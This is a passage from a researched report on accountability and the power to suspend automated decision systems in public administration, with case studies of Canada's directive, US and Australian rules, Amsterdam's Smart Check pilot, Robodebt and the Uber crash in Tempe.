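Bank models are a closer comparison for benefits and hiring, because their errors also take months or years to appear. Banks' validators compare a model's predictions with what later happened, and an employer could do the same with the people its software recommended. This check leaves out the people who were turned down, because a bank never learns whether they would have repaid the loan and an employer never learns how they would have done the job. An employer would have to interview some of the candidates its software rejected to find out how often it rejects good ones.

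## How have governments assigned responsibility for their own systems?

Canada, the United States and Australia require government agencies to name senior officials who are accountable for automated systems or AI, but they leave it largely unclear who may switch a system off. In the best-documented case of a government stopping its own system, Amsterdam ended a trial of a welfare fraud model in 2023 because the alderman for social affairs decided that it had failed.

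### Canada's four levels

Canada has had binding rules for its federal departments since 2019. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the assistant deputy minister in charge of a programme is responsible for any automated system it uses to make or support decisions about people. The deputy head, who runs the department, may name someone else. The responsible official must have the system assessed and tested for bias before launch, monitor its results on a schedule, train staff and tell people how to challenge a decision.

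The directive is broader than the European laws described earlier. It covers simple rules as well as machine learning, so it would apply to a two-line formula for ranking benefit claims. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it also applies when an officer makes the final decision, so a department cannot avoid the rules by adding a case reviewer.

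How much a department must do depends on the system's impact level. The table uses the directive's 2023 wording.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely impact | Little or none, brief | Moderate, short-term | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Final decision | The system may make it | The system may make it | A person | A person |
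| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Who approves operation | Nobody | Nobody | Deputy head | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Approval at the upper levels is a real check, because someone senior to the programme's own managers can refuse to let a system start. But approval happens only once, before launch, and the directive does not list suspending a system among the responsible official's tasks. An assistant deputy minister who runs a programme can presumably stop using the software, but a deputy or duty manager who finds a fault outside office hours would have no written authority to do so.

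### How a department scores its own system

Departments calculate the impact level themselves with a questionnaire. In the version that the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* described in May 2026, 65 questions measure risk and are worth up to 169 points in total. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risk, such as consulting outsiders or keeping an audit trail. If the department earns at least 80% of these points, it may deduct 15% from its risk score.

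Suppose the benefits office's claim-screening model scores 92 risk points. Its percentage is:

92 / 169 ≈ 54%, which is Level III

If the office also earns 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk, just over 80%, the result changes:

0.85 × 92 / 169 ≈ 46%, which is Level II

The model has moved from a level that requires a person to make every final decision to one that lets the model decide alone. Under the 2023 wording, the office would no longer need the deputy head's approval either. With the same deduction, a system with a raw score as high as 88% can avoid Level IV and the need for Treasury Board approval. Some of the measures that qualify for the deduction make harm less likely. But a good audit trail only makes a wrongful refusal easier to correct later, and does not help the claimant pay rent in the meantime.

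Under the instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so ignorance about a system can lower its level. This problem is limited because the department must complete the questionnaire again before launch and publish the result, and outside experts must review systems above Level I.

### What Canada changed in 2025

Canada's government amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen senior officials' accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) had proposed that the assistant deputy minister approve every system at Levels I and II, along with a summary of how each system met the rules. It also proposed that departments record complaints,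 unexpected effects and human overrides, and use those records to find faults.

That last proposal would give the responsible official much of the evidence a steward needs. But the review also proposed deleting a requirement in the 2023 wording that some systems have continuity plans in case they became unavailable, which is close to requiring a fallback. Its reason was that the government's security policy already covered this. A security policy may prepare a department for an outage, but the department also needs to be ready for when it chooses to switch off a system that is running normally but producing bad results.

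In January 2026 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026) gave departments' chief data officers the lead on AI governance. The guide covers business value, data quality, skills and old infrastructure, and recommends measuring AI performance throughout its use, but does not mention a power to stop an AI system. A Canadian department may therefore have one senior official responsible for the programme and another leading on AI, with no written rule about which of them can suspend a model.

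The directive has no general procedure for waiving its requirements, but it doesn't cover several bodies. The 2023 wording excluded the Auditor General, the Privacy Commissioner and other officers who report to Parliament, and the 2024 review proposed to include them. The tax agency is also exempt, according to Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide from a Canadian software firm. The guide also says that systems older than the 2025 amendment had until 24 June 2026 to comply, and that no independent body enforces the rules. The secretariat's chief information officer oversees compliance, and the Treasury Board can impose penalties on departments and individuals.

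### What Canada's published records show

Departments had published only 18 impact assessments by about mid-2024, more than four years after the rules began to apply to new systems, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. The law professor Teresa Scassa also notes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that only some of the assessments are on the government's public portal.

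Eighteen seems low given how many systems departments may need to assess. The federal government's first register of AI, released in November 2025, lists more than 400 systems from 42 institutions (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that about 39% of the systems, or some 160, were in production and 44% were still in development.

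The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the register includes translation tools and office chatbots that make no decisions about anyone. It also includes systems that do affect people. Das and colleagues class 86% of the systems as internal, meaning that government staff use them, but an internal tool can still determine whose file an officer opens. One helps border officers flag high-risk travellers and draws on 28 banks of personal data. Another sorts employment insurance cases to find those where a recalculation would change nothing.

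Each entry in the register gives details such as the system's purpose, users, developer, vendor and data sources. Das and colleagues found little about how departments train staff to interpret outputs, and many entries mention no limitations or risk of error. The fields the researchers list do not include a responsible official. A claimant who suspects a fault can look up which company built the system but not whom to ask to stop it, even though the impact assessment starts with the assistant deputy minister's name.

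The register also leaves out most of the government. Canada has over 200 federal departments and agencies, and Das and colleagues could not tell from the register whether the missing ones use no AI or have not reported it. The government consulted the public on a better version from January to March 2026 and planned to publish the responses in the autumn, according to its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

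### A chief AI officer in every American agency

American federal agencies follow Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued on 3 April 2025. According to AGORA's summary, *Memo 25-21*, each agency must appoint a chief AI officer, write an AI strategy and manage the risks of high-impact uses. The memo replaced one from the Biden administration but kept much of its substance. The surviving requirements include testing before use, written impact assessments, continuous monitoring and opportunities for human intervention, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

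The requirements apply to AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, according to the definition quoted in Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. Under this wording, an agency could argue that a fraud score is one consideration among many and that the model is therefore not high-impact. SCHUFA made a similar argument about its credit scores.

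Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* explains that agencies must train the people who oversee high-impact systems, build in safeguards for human intervention and offer appeals. They must stop or pause any high-impact system that does not meet the minimum requirements. This duty is firmer than anything in Canada's directive. An agency that has skipped a required test must stop or pause the system even if nobody has shown that it causes harm. But a system can pass every required test and still go wrong later, and then the agency depends on its monitoring.

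The chief AI officer's most distinctive power is to keep a non-compliant system running. The officer can waive one or more of the requirements, but the agency must make the waiver public, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a law firm's summary. A waiver can be legitimate, for example when a veterans' hospital hasn't finished the paperwork for a diagnostic tool but switching the tool off would put patients at greater risk.

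But the officer who grants the waiver is also supposed to promote AI. MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, quotes a fact sheet describing the officers as "change agents and AI advocates". The White House (2025) presented the policy as a way to remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" and make agencies more efficient. An officer whose success depends on how much AI the agency adopts has a reason to waive a requirement that delays adoption. Banks kept validation separate from the business units that use models to avoid the same conflict.

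Publishing the waivers is the main protection against this. Hunton reports that agencies must justify each waiver and must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. Outsiders can then see which requirements an agency set aside and ask why. They learn much less from an inventory without waivers, because it may mean either that every system meets the requirements or that the agency has not classified its riskiest systems as high-impact.

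### Australia's owners for each use

Australia began by making one person responsible in each agency. Its first policy on AI in government took effect on 1 September 2024 and the second version on 15 December 2025, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025). The policy applies to most central government bodies. The APS Academy's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, a summary for civil servants, describes "accountable officials" as the senior people who put the policy into practice in their agencies. An agency must notify the Digital Transformation Agency whenever it appoints or changes one.

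An official responsible for carrying out a policy across a large department cannot watch every model in it, any more than a senior manager at a British bank can. The second version therefore adds an "accountable use case owner" for each use of AI that the policy covers. Agencies must keep an internal register of these uses. If one product serves several purposes, Digital Transformation Agency rules let the agency either treat them as a single use and apply the rules for the riskiest, or appoint a separate owner for each.

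This comes closer to stewardship than the Canadian or American arrangement, because a named person is assigned to a particular use for as long as it lasts. It also accounts for the fact that the same software can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. A text summariser may need little attention when staff use it for meeting notes, but much more when they use it for asylum interviews.

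The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* recommends that agencies consider splitting the owner's role between business and technology staff. Owners must have the skills to identify risks or be able to get help from people who do. Internally, according to its own statement, the Digital Transformation Agency assigns each computer system an owner and each use of AI an executive sponsor, and the two are jointly responsible for safe use and monitoring.

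Two people who share a role may both fail to take responsibility for it, as in Gaube and colleagues' hiring example. An agency that splits a role should write down which person acts first. Australia has particular reason to care about this after Robodebt, the automated debt scheme discussed earlier.

The table sets the three schemes side by side.

| | Canada | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
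| Who is named | Assistant deputy minister for the programme | Chief AI officer for the agency | Accountable official for the agency, owner for each covered use |
| Stopping a system | Senior approval before launch at the upper levels, no stated power to suspend later | Agency must stop or pause non-compliant high-impact AI | Agency must have a way to manage AI incidents |
| Exceptions | Some bodies excluded, no general waiver | Chief AI officer may waive requirements publicly | Some bodies excluded |
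| What the public can see | Impact assessments and a register | Yearly inventory and waivers | Yearly statement on the agency's approach, while registers of uses are internal |

### New York City's algorithms officer

New York City tried a single post for the whole city before any of these schemes took its present form. In November 2019, after a task force on automated decision systems had finished its work, Mayor Bill de Blasio's Executive Order 50 created the post of "algorithms management and policy officer" in the Mayor's Office of Operations.

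The officer had less power than the title suggested. The officer could write guidance, advise agencies, collect information about the tools they used and receive questions from the public. Agencies such as the police and the child welfare service kept control of their software, and the order gave the officer no power to suspend it. The main public product was a report on the tools agencies had disclosed for 2020, which had fewer than twenty entries for one of the largest city governments in the world.

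The post lasted little more than two years. In January 2022 a new mayor, Eric Adams, reorganised the city's technology offices, and the officer's work passed to what became the Office of Technology and Innovation. In an audit published in February 2023, the New York State Comptroller concluded that the city had no effective framework for governing its use of AI. The city published an AI action plan that October.

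The requirement that agencies report their algorithmic tools every year proved more durable than the rest of the arrangement. The council had put this duty into law, in Local Law 35 of 2022, so it did not depend on the mayor, whereas a new mayor could abolish a post created by executive order.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam used its power to stop its own welfare AI system. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* investigated the case with access to the city's records and published their findings in June 2025. The fullest account in English is *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, by Guo, Geiger and Braun.

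The city wanted a model, called Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that might contain errors or fraud before it paid any money. Caseworkers already chose some applications for investigation, which could mean a search through bank statements or a visit to the applicant's home. Officials hoped the model would choose better than the caseworkers, so that fewer people would go through a needless investigation. The model would only flag applications, and a person would still investigate and decide.

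The designers tried hard to be fair. They chose an "explainable boosting" model, which shows how much each factor adds to a score. It used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and brought in outside advisers.

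Leaving out nationality did not prevent bias. When the city tested the first version, the model wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others. To correct this, the team reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence on the model and others less. The gap largely closed in further tests on past cases.

### The welfare recipients' objections

The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their representatives, which opposed the project. Its members worried about discrimination and about a system that treated people who needed help with suspicion, and they questioned whether the city should build it at all. Making the model fairer could not resolve that objection, because the city would still use it to screen every applicant.

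The city went ahead with the pilot. The council, like Ofqual's advisory group, could advise but not veto. Under Green's proposal for public approval in advance, the city would have had to consider the recipients' question before starting the pilot.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

In spring 2023 the city tried Smart Check on roughly 1,600 live applications over about three months. The results were poor on each of the city's aims. The model flagged more people than caseworkers did, so it would have led to more investigations, and it was no better at finding applications with real problems. The bias had also come back in another form, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

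The tests on past cases had missed this. One likely reason is that the training data covered only people whom caseworkers had already chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered everyone who applied. Correcting a bias among people who were investigated does not guarantee that the system will be unbiased among all applicants.

A pilot of this size could also have missed a smaller bias. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 5% of each sex. The standard error of the gap between them would be:

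√(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 800) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points

A true gap of one point would mean a fifth more wrongful investigations for one group, but it would be indistinguishable from chance. A city that passed its pilot would still have needed someone to watch the totals afterwards.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. The city had spent about €500,000 on the project, not counting a smaller contract with the consultancy Deloitte. Caseworkers continued to select applications themselves.

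### Who could stop it, and why that was possible

Groot Wassink had the authority because he was responsible for welfare in the city's government, and he had to answer to an elected council for how he used it. The project team did the steward's daily work of testing the model and comparing its results with the caseworkers', and he acted on what the team found. The arrangement worked because the evidence reached someone with the power to use it, unlike the unread emails at Knight Capital.

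Several things made the decision easier. The city had stated what the model was supposed to achieve, so it could judge whether the results fell short. Caseworkers had never stopped choosing applications, so the city already had a working fallback. No other part of the welfare office depended on the model. The trial also had an end date, so the model would stop unless the city decided to continue it. The charter for the imaginary benefits office has an end date for the same reason.

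Political conditions probably helped too. The Dutch national government fell in 2021 after the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, so an alderman who ended a flawed fraud model in 2023 could expect more praise than blame. The decision might have been harder if the scandal had instead been about large-scale fraud by claimants.

The case is weaker evidence about systems in routine use. Ending a planned trial is much easier than suspending a model that has run for five years and replaced half of the caseworkers. The decision also came months after the live trial, a delay that was acceptable because the model was no longer scoring applications. The decision did nothing for applicants the model had wrongly sent for investigation during the trial.

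### Do these posts produce only paperwork?

Critics argue that naming officials and publishing registers lets governments look accountable without changing how they use their systems. Das and colleagues warn that Canada's register could turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise". The FedScoop opinion piece *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* argues that at American agencies, someone must have the power to suspend a system and must accept responsibility when things go wrong, or human involvement becomes a formality.

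Some of the evidence supports them. Canada's departments had published few assessments after four years, and New York's officer left behind a short list. In Australia, the statements that agencies publish about their use of AI can be nearly interchangeable. ANU Cybernetics' *Artificial intelligence transparency statement*, part of a project that tracks them, marks passages in one department's statement as template language and others as shared with nine other agencies. A department that copies its description of how it oversees AI may not have thought much about that oversight. However, the same tracker recorded six changes to the statement between November 2025 and May 2026, although the policy requires an update only once a year, so somebody was at least maintaining it.

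Shared wording can also be harmless. Ten agencies that use the same chatbot under the same policy may have little new to add, and standard statements are easier to compare. The more serious weakness is that these documents describe arrangements, and none of the three national schemes requires an agency to publish how often its officials suspended a system, how long a suspension took or what they found. Publishing this information would be the best way to answer the critics.

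Paperwork has also helped outsiders find faults. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) examined a provincial service that uses facial recognition to confirm people's identity online. Ontario's own AI directive, which is separate from the federal one, requires testing. The auditors found that the vendor's test reports had gaps and that the ministry had not addressed them. The directive had not ensured that the ministry did so, but it gave the auditors a standard to hold the ministry to, and the reports gave them something to check.

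Das and colleagues could describe what Canada's register omits only because the government had published all 409 entries. In Amsterdam, written aims and test results allowed the alderman to justify stopping the model and journalists to examine the decision afterwards. Such records are most useful when someone outside the agency reads them and someone inside has the authority to act. In Canada, outsiders have started to read the records, but an assistant deputy minister who wanted to suspend a model would still have to work out whether they had the authority to do so.

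## What happens when responsibility and authority come apart?

The people who could stop a system may let it do harm for years if nobody has to answer for failing to stop it, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme. A person who answers for a system but has little power over it can take the blame for other people's decisions. A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 comes close to this, although the person convicted was also at fault.

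### How Robodebt produced false debts

A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. In the report's overview, the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, described the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, on the legal blog barnoldlaw, 2023).

Robodebt needed only division, not AI, to estimate people's incomes. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office knew only what employers had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. Unless the recipient supplied better evidence, the scheme divided that total by the number of fortnights in that period and treated the result as the person's income in each one.

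Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The tax record shows A$13,000, which the software spreads over 26 fortnights:

13,000 / 26 = A$500 a fortnight

Under a simplified rule, benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The software then calculates that the student received too much in all 13 fortnights:

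13 × 0.50 × (500 − 100) = A$2,600

A 10% penalty could bring the demand to A$2,860, although the student owes nothing. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had previously used averaging only in limited circumstances, often where the recipient agreed that the figure was right.

### How the department removed the human checks

Before Robodebt, the department's staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to provide details. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week. Recipients had to explain the mismatch online, sometimes for jobs they had left five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

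The department left its compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would respond online. In 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact, so the department could expect to apply averaging to most of the others. By 27 January 2017, it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online system.

An earlier section cited the EDPS's account of staff who processed debt notices without proper review. In the online phase, there was hardly any review at all. The royal commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts", as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). But bringing back case reviewers would not have been enough if they had followed the same rule. They would still have approved unlawful debts based on averaged figures, so someone had to stop the averaging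 itself.

### Where the legal warnings stalled

Human Services ran the scheme, but a separate Department of Social Services was responsible for policy and had its own lawyers. The table traces the main warnings.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' lawyers doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | A note told ministers in February 2015 that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging and claimed that no new law was necessary |
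| December 2016 to January 2017 | News reports and a national welfare organisation described false debts | Human Services paused the online system to fix practical problems, then resumed |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, examined whether the scheme was lawful | Social Services at first withheld the 2014 advice, then gave a false explanation for it. The Ombudsman accepted that the system followed the law |
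| Over several years | Tribunal members set aside averaged debts | Human Services corrected those cases and continued averaging |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible | Nobody finalised the draft or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors found no legal basis for a debt that a recipient was challenging in court | Human Services recalculated the debt as nil, hoping to end the case, but sought further advice |
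| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not prove a debt | In November the government stopped relying solely on them |

The pause in January 2017 shows that Human Services could stop the system when it wanted to. According to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, the department used the pause to deal with problems in the rollout. It then resumed the system without settling whether averaging was lawful.

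In the tribunal cases, people could override single outputs, but nobody acted on the pattern. Each decision cancelled one person's debt, but its reasoning applied to everyone whose debt rested on averaging alone. The department should have referred such decisions to Social Services to consider an appeal. Instead, it mostly carried out the tribunal's orders and ignored the reasoning. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn of them.

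Divided responsibility is only part of the explanation. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes wrote of "dishonesty and collusion to prevent the Scheme's lack of legal foundation coming to light". A steward at Human Services might have been misled, as the Ombudsman was, and would have worked for managers who had promised large savings. The government expected the budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. In addition to a formal appointment, an effective steward would have needed direct access to the legal advice and protection from those managers.

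In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. It also wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. By then the demands had already distressed people, and debt collectors had pursued some of them.

### Who answered for Robodebt

In September 2024, almost five years after the averaging stopped, the Australian Public Service Commission made the first formal findings of misconduct. It found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, Kathryn Campbell and Renee Leon, had breached their code of conduct 97 times, according to The New Daily's *Department bosses named in scathing robodebt report* (2024).

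The royal commission had also referred six people to the NACC, which at first declined to investigate. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reports that the NACC argued another inquiry was unlikely to find significant new evidence and would not add value in the public interest. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, then reconsidered the decision and concluded that an investigation was in the public interest, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. The NACC began work in April 2025 and published its findings in March 2026.

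The NACC found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. Serena Wilson, then a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, who had authorised work on the proposal as minister and later became prime minister.

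The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because it considered the admissible evidence too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions made during its investigation could not be used in a criminal court. Both corruption findings concern deception, so an official who knew of the legal doubts and let the scheme run, but deceived nobody, could have helped prolong it without being corrupt in this sense. The misconduct findings, which include failures of care and diligence, come closer to holding people responsible for not stopping the scheme.

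### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was alone behind the wheel. She was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds in its 2019 report. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was roughly 100 metres away. Its classification of her changed between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and with each change it lost track of where she had been heading. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings.

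The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. The warning therefore sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg. The car, a Volvo, came with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it during automated driving to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. The Volvo system would have prevented the collision in most of the scenarios Volvo later simulated.

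The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked up about a second before impact. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed.

The NTSB also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed to the crash. The company's self-driving unit had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. A few months before the crash, it had cut the crew in each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings for signs of inattention. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's weak supervision of the tests and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

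In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already reached a civil settlement with members of Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez could see the road and brake, so she had some power to prevent the crash. But doing so depended on her staying alert for hours in a car that usually needed no help, which people do badly. Uber's managers could have kept the second operator, left the emergency braking on or watched the recordings. Any of these might have saved Herzberg, even with a distracted operator.

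### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. This person is the nearest human operator, and blaming them protects the technology's reputation. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) add in *Humans in the Loop* that it shields the people who designed, bought or deployed the system, some of whom may have been better able to prevent the accident.

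An operator can be a moral crumple zone and still be at fault. Vasquez neglected her job, and a court could reasonably hold her responsible for that. She resembles a moral crumple zone because prosecutors charged only her, although investigators had also found faults in Uber's design, staffing and supervision.

Crootof and colleagues argue that the law encourages such outcomes by putting people into automated processes without specifying their role. They list nine possible roles. A person may be there to correct errors, take over when the system breaks down, explain decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, accept responsibility or slow the process down. A person may also be there to connect the system to its users, preserve a human job or merely show that someone has done something about the risks.

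Uber's operator was supposed to correct errors and take over in an emergency, which requires working conditions that keep a person alert and give them time to act, but a person can take the blame without those conditions. If neither the law nor the employer specifies the operator's role, an organisation can describe the operator as a safeguard before an accident and as the person responsible afterwards.

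The same paper describes a reasoning mistake it calls the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers assume that combining the two will bring out the best of both, and overlook the new errors that arise when control passes between them. In 16 known crashes, Tesla's Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact. Crootof and colleagues suggest that Tesla may have wanted to shift blame to the drivers. The timing alone cannot establish that motive, but it shows that a driver can be formally in control with no time to act.

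### Liable, but not in control

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, calls a process "quasi-automation" if people do little more than rubber-stamp the output of an otherwise automated system. One of his examples is software that picks out air passengers for police to search at the border. Officers formally decide whom to search and are personally liable for mistakes, while the developers face no comparable liability. Wagner believes officers would hardly ever ignore the software's suggestions. He relies partly on conversations with people who know the field, so the example is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

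He offers seven signs of quasi-automation:

- the person has little time for each decision
- the person is poorly qualified for the task
- the person faces heavy liability if the system fails
- the employer gives little psychological or other support
- the person has to adapt to the system more than it suits the person
- relevant information is missing
- the person has little authority to change a decision, or rarely does so.

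Heavy liability is the most original sign on this list and probably the least reliable by itself. Surgeons also face heavy liability, but their work isn't rubber-stamping. The last sign has a weakness discussed in an earlier section, because a reviewer should rarely disagree with an accurate system. Several signs together are more convincing, especially heavy liability combined with a few seconds per decision.

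Wagner cites research on self-driving cars in which drivers took about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. A warning 0.2 seconds before impact was useless by that standard. Vasquez's inattention still mattered because an operator who was already watching the road would have needed less time.

Wagner objects to what he calls binary liability, the assumption that either the person or the machine must be at fault. He prefers the "just culture" of European civil aviation. A 2014 EU regulation defines this as a culture in which front-line staff are not punished for decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but gross negligence is not tolerated. This might not have protected an operator who kept looking at her phone, but it would have made it harder to end the inquiry into blame with her.

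### Humanwashing

A company may also mention human oversight mainly to reassure the public. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare this to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They also object to the phrase "human in the loop". In robotics, a control loop carries information from sensors to a controller and instructions back to the machine, so a person can be part of it. Most systems that make decisions about people have no such return path. In everyday speech, keeping someone "in the loop" means only keeping them informed.

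Replacing the phrase "human in the loop" would not do much, because a company could make the same empty promise about "human oversight". Wilson and colleagues propose a more useful test. When a company mentions a human in the loop, they suggest asking whether the person helps to train the system or takes part in its decisions, what effect the person is supposed to have, and what evidence there is of that effect. They consider the claim likely to be humanwashing if the person has no evident effect on decisions. A company that has never measured the effect may have a useful reviewer without knowing it, but it should not advertise the reviewer as a safeguard.

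Robodebt's defenders similarly used oversight for reassurance, although the overseer was an outside body. Ministers and officials cited the Ombudsman's favourable April 2017 report as proof that the scheme was lawful, even though Social Services had misled the Ombudsman during the investigation.

### Does naming one person help?

Supporters of named responsibility, such as Rosenbacke and colleagues, could reply that these criticisms excuse too much. If one person knows they will be blamed, they have a strong reason to pay attention and can't leave the job to someone else.

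Robodebt partly supports this reply. No one acted on the solicitors' draft advice of August 2018, and no one had to decide by a set date whether averaging could continue in the meantime. If one official had been responsible for that decision, ignoring the advice would at least have been harder. But naming an official would not have helped if that person had never seen the advice or could not pause the scheme.

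The Tempe crash is evidence that naming a responsible person is not enough. After Uber removed the second operator, Vasquez was clearly the only person in the car responsible for watching the road, and she still looked away. One crash cannot show how operators in general respond to sole responsibility, and some may well become more careful. But it does show that the prospect of blame does not reliably keep a person alert through a dull task, so the employer has to provide other protection.

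### Matching liability to power

Both arguments hold if a person's liability does not exceed the powers, information and time they have. Wagner argues that people with little control should not carry heavy liability. Crootof and colleagues likewise consider it legitimate to hold a person responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. An organisation that wants to hold a steward responsible must therefore provide the working conditions described earlier or accept more of the liability itself.

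This limit protects people like Vasquez from carrying all the blame, but it would not have stopped Robodebt, where people with considerable power faced no consequences for years. Under Wagner's principle, people with more control should also accept more liability. The table applies both parts of the principle to the two cases.

| | Power | Information | Time | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
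| Senior officials, Robodebt | Could pause the scheme or seek a change in the law | Legal doubts on file from 2014, though not all officials knew of them | Years | Misconduct findings against 12 current and former officials, corruption findings against two, no referral for prosecution |
| Safety operator, Tempe | Could brake and steer | A view of the road and a warning that came too late | Seconds | Criminal conviction and probation |
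| Uber's managers | Could restore the second operator and the emergency braking | Recordings of operators that they rarely checked | Months | No criminal charges |

The operator had the least power and time of the three, yet only she was convicted of a crime. The comparison is imperfect because criminal courts require proof against a particular person or company, and proving that an operator looked at her phone is easier than proving that a manager's staffing decision caused a death.

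Tying liability to what people know also tempts them to avoid learning about problems. A manager who never watches the recordings can claim not to have known that operators were distracted. During Robodebt, the government hired the consultancy PwC to help improve the scheme but never took delivery of its critical report. Liability should therefore also cover what a person could easily have found out and had a duty to check.

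The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a rule that would make such ignorance harder to maintain. Within three months of receiving draft legal advice, a department would have to finalise it or record why it decided not to. Under that rule, Social Services would have had to finalise the solicitors' draft or record its reasons by November 2018, a year before the government stopped relying on averages alone.

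## Can a person be steward of AI agents that act on their own?

One person can be the steward of a thousand AI agents but can't check everything they do, so the steward has to set the agents' limits in advance, monitor their combined activity and be able to stop them. This works where mistakes are small or easy to reverse, but it is much less safe where agents could do serious harm before anyone noticed.

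An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that plans the steps towards a goal and carries them out in other software. The claim-screening model in the benefits office only flags claims, which then wait in a queue for an officer to decide. An agent could ask a claimant for payslips, read them, update the record and send the payment, so a wrong payment could leave the office's account before an officer had checked it.

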